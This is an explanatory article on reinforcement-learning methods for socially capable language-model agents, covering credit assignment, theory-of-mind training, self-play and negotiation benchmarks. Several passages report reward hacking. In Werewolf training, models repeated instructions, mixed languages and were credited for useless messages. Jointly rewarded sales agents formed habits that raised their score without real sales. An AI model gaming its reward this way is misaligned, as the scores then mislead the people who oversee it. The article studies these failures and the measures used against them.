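One score at the end doesn't show which messages helped. Jiang and colleagues therefore assign credit in two steps. A second network, the critic, estimates during the conversation what the final score will be. If $V_k$ is its estimate for turn $k$ and $R$ is the final score, a simplified version of the credit for each turn is

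$$A_k = (V_{k+1} - V_k) + 0.9\,A_{k+1}$$

and the last turn gets $R$ minus the critic's estimate for that turn. Suppose Mia speaks twice, the critic's estimates are 5 and then 7, and her final score is 8. Her second message gets a credit of 1. Her first gets 2 for the rise in the estimate and 0.9 from the later turn, which makes 2.9. The method then treats each turn's credit as a reward at the end of that message and divides it among the message's tokens in a similar way. Without the first step, the training would treat the whole conversation as one very long text, and the credit for individual tokens would become very noisy.

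Jiang and colleagues tested the result by having the trained model talk to the original Qwen model in 100 conversations. GPT-5 gave the trained model moderately higher scores on the criteria used in training. The improvement was larger on five new criteria, including empathy, persuasion and willingness to compromise. In one example, a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises to go to a salad bar tomorrow. In another, Sophia offers her apples at $1.80 if Mia buys in bulk.

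Such compromises make sense even though each character has its own reward, because the judge gives partial credit for partly achieving a goal and also scores the relationship. A friendly compromise can therefore score higher than a stubborn refusal. But GPT-5 supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so a model that had merely learned which phrases GPT-5 rates as empathetic would also score higher. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), an earlier attempt to train models on these scenarios, found that GPT-4 rated the trained models' abilities much higher than human raters did.

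Jiang and colleagues ran into such reward hacking during training. A useless message can get credit because the conversation ended well. The problem was worse in *Werewolf*, a hidden-role game in which the model played both teams. One team always wins, so training rewarded that team's messages even when both teams played badly. The models repeated the game's instructions and mixed languages. To prevent this, the researchers first fine-tuned the models on good conversations. They also had GPT-5 check every message, cancelled the turn's reward if the message failed, and stopped training when too many messages failed. Without these measures, the training produced little of value.

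The trained model won 72% of *Werewolf* games as the werewolves, up from about 55%. Jiang and colleagues report that 59% of surviving werewolves had hidden their identity, compared with 35% of eliminated ones. This suggests that hiding their identity helps werewolves win, but showing that training made them do it more often would require a comparison with the untrained model.

### Keeping the guesses that lead to good conversations

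Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, make the guesses about mental states explicit and let the outcome of the conversation decide which ones to train on. Take their example of two friends camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. Their method, ToMAgent, works as follows:

1. The model reads the opening of the conversation and writes two alternative descriptions of the mental states involved, covering its own character and the partner. One might say that the partner is cold and uncomfortable.
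2. For each description, it writes two possible next messages.
3. Another model plays the partner, and the conversation continues for up to four turns from each of the four messages.
4. A judge scores how well each character has reached their goal, from 0 to 10, and averages the two scores.
5. The researchers keep every pair of description and message that averages at least 9. If there are none, they keep the best pair.

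They then fine-tune the model to write the selected description from the conversation, and the selected message from the conversation and that description. Unlike in the experiment with GPT-5.2's written steps, the model wrote the training text itself, and simulated conversations determined which parts to keep.

On the hardest SOTOPIA scenarios, the average goal scores were:

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
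|---|---|---|---|
| No descriptions, no training | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Prompted for descriptions, no training | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on messages only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on descriptions and messages | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

Prompting alone helped here, unlike in SocialRL, perhaps because the tasks reward different things. A SOTOPIA score rises when both sides are satisfied, so thinking about the partner's feelings tends to help. In SocialRL, the reward depends on the model's own outcome, and the prompt also required a prediction that the small model made poorly.

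The higher scores don't show that the descriptions were accurate, because the method keeps a description if the conversation went well, whether or not it was true of the partner. A guess that the other camper is afraid of the dark could lead to an offer to share the blanket, and the method would keep that guess even if the camper was only cold. Hwang and colleagues say they aim for useful mental states rather than a single true one. But SOTOPIA gives every character a written goal, so researchers could at least check whether the guesses about goals become more accurate.

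After training, 78% of the 3B model's descriptions were about the partner's state of mind, up from 72%. It also wrote more about intentions and less about emotions. It compromised and proposed solutions more often in successful conversations, but some of its failures came from ignoring the partner's preferences. Better tactics would explain these results at least as well as better models of the partner would.

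### Testing the tactics separately

To separate the two, researchers need to know what the partner really expects, which they can when the partner is a program like the hide-and-seek opponents used by Xie and colleagues. Besides testing GPT-5.4, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on good moves from recorded games. The model then played 50-round matches, scoring +1 for each win and −1 for each loss. Against a sophisticated opponent from its training, its average score rose from −13.5 to +2.3 as the seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as the hider.

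Another version learned to write out its strategy as well as its moves, and it also played better. But its estimates of what the opponent expected were less accurate than always guessing 50%. Although this check covered only six short games, it suggests that a model can learn to play much better without learning what its opponent believes.

The model's results against GPT-5.4, which it hadn't trained with, were uneven. The version trained only on moves averaged +1.9 as the seeker but −14.7 as the hider. Reinforcement learning also gave uneven results. One model beat a simple program that repeats a winning move and switches after a loss by more than 30 points per match, but it lost to GPT-5.4 by 8.6 as the seeker and 17.5 as the hider.

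Xie and colleagues also trained the model directly on the probabilities of the opponent's next move. This cut its average squared error from 0.081 to 0.010 when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings. In a further test, removing the description made the error about four times as large. They then continued training one version of the model with the description in every example and another with it in only half. When they tested both without the description, the version trained with it in half the examples had about a third less error, though it didn't do better against every opponent. So a model may need practice at working out what kind of opponent it faces, as well as direct training in prediction.

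### Partners the model hasn't met

In self-play, a model trains with a copy of itself, so its partner improves along with it and needs no human effort. In some strictly competitive two-player games, self-play is theoretically guaranteed to lead to optimal play if the model is large enough and trains for long enough. This guarantee doesn't hold when players also have to cooperate, because two copies can settle on arbitrary habits. For example, when negotiating over a book, they might learn that whoever speaks first gets it. They would then always reach a deal with each other, but a stranger who spoke second and wanted the book would refuse.

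The results of Hwang and colleagues may include some of this effect, because both characters in their main test were copies of the same trained model. On the hardest scenarios, training raised the 3B model's goal score by 0.61 compared with prompting alone. When an untrained 3B model played the partner, the average score of the two characters rose by only 0.19. That is less than a third of the original gain, although one would expect about half with only one trained character. For the 7B model, the gain fell from 0.46 to 0.14. The trained 7B model still improved its own result with most partners, but the 3B model's own result was sometimes worse than before training.

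Training against one fixed partner has a similar problem. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, compared this with training two separate models together, each with its own reward. In Deal or No Deal, Qwen-3.5-9B reached an agreement in these shares of games:

| Training partner | With that partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Qwen-3.5-9B | 90% | 79% | 60% | 56% |
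| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 88% | 86% | 46% |
| A partner that also learned | 97% | 93–95% | 93–98% | 71–72% |

The ranges cover the two models that learned together, which did better with unfamiliar partners than either model trained against a fixed one. The model trained against Qwen did much worse with DeepSeek, which suggests that it had learned Qwen's habits. The one trained against DeepSeek did just as well with GLM-5.2, so training against a fixed partner doesn't always cause this problem.

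Wang and colleagues treat the low agreement between copies as further evidence that the models had exploited their training partners. The models may instead have learned to hold out for good terms, which often prevents a deal when both sides do it. Even the models that learned together fell from 97% to about 71%, so some of their success with each other also depended on shared habits.

In a second task, a model selling cars by telephone tried to get customers to accept a follow-up contact. GPT-5.5 played the customers in the test. When the seller and the customer had trained together with separate rewards, the seller succeeded at least once in three calls with 89.6% of customers. When they had shared a single reward, the seller succeeded with only 38% of customers, because the pair had developed habits that raised their joint score without making real sales.

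Training against a pool of different partners, which might be expected to prevent such habits, barely improved the seller. It succeeded with 62.8% of customers before any reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues trained it against a pool of three fixed models, the rate rose to 64.2%, compared with 84.6% after training against DeepSeek alone. They suggest that what the seller learned from one partner interfered with what it learned from another.

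*PopGen* (2026) found the opposite in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. Training with a more varied set of partners raised the average reward with new partners, though using more than four added little. The trained player adapted its role to its partner, serving the soup if the partner fetched onions and cooking if the partner picked up the dish. In one kitchen, a player trained by self-play earned no reward with its worst partner.

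The difference may come from how the partners behave. *PopGen* chose partners for their differences in behaviour, which required the player to take different roles. Three chatbots from different companies may all act like much the same customer. The two models that Wang and colleagues trained together also met some variety, because about a third of their conversations paired one model with an older version of the other. When the researchers removed the older versions and made both models learn at the same pace, the seller's messages turned into repetitive templates. Because they made both changes at once, the value of the older versions remains unclear.

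None of these experiments tested the trained models with people, but Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, did. They had copies of GPT-3.5 play 500 games of Deal or No Deal, fine-tuned the model on the games with above-average scores, and repeated this up to ten times. They varied the reward with the formula

$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

where $X$ is the player's own score and $Y$ is the partner's. With $\lambda = 1$ the players cooperate fully, with $\lambda = 0$ each cares only about its own score, and with $\lambda = -1$ they compete strictly.

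Self-play also improved the model's scores with human partners. Its average rose from 0.8 to 4.9 when each side cared only about its own score, and from 4.6 to 11.6 when they cooperated. So self-play can teach a model about more than itself. In strict competition, however, the model got better at reaching agreements with copies of itself but not with GPT-4, and in early trials it routinely failed to reach agreements with people.

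However, most of what carried over seems to have been an ability to follow the rules. Before training, GPT-3.5 often invented items or made impossible proposals, and it reached an agreement in 13% of the games with people in which each side played for its own score. After training, it reached one in 76.5%. Further rounds of self-play didn't raise its score in the games with people that ended in an agreement. Half of the trained model's games still ended without a deal or with one that could have been better for one side without being worse for the other.

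Without this training, GPT-4 already averaged 4.3 points against a copy of itself, compared with 0.4 for GPT-3.5. Current models would have even less to learn about the rules, so repeating the experiment with one would show more clearly whether self-play also improves how a model deals with people.
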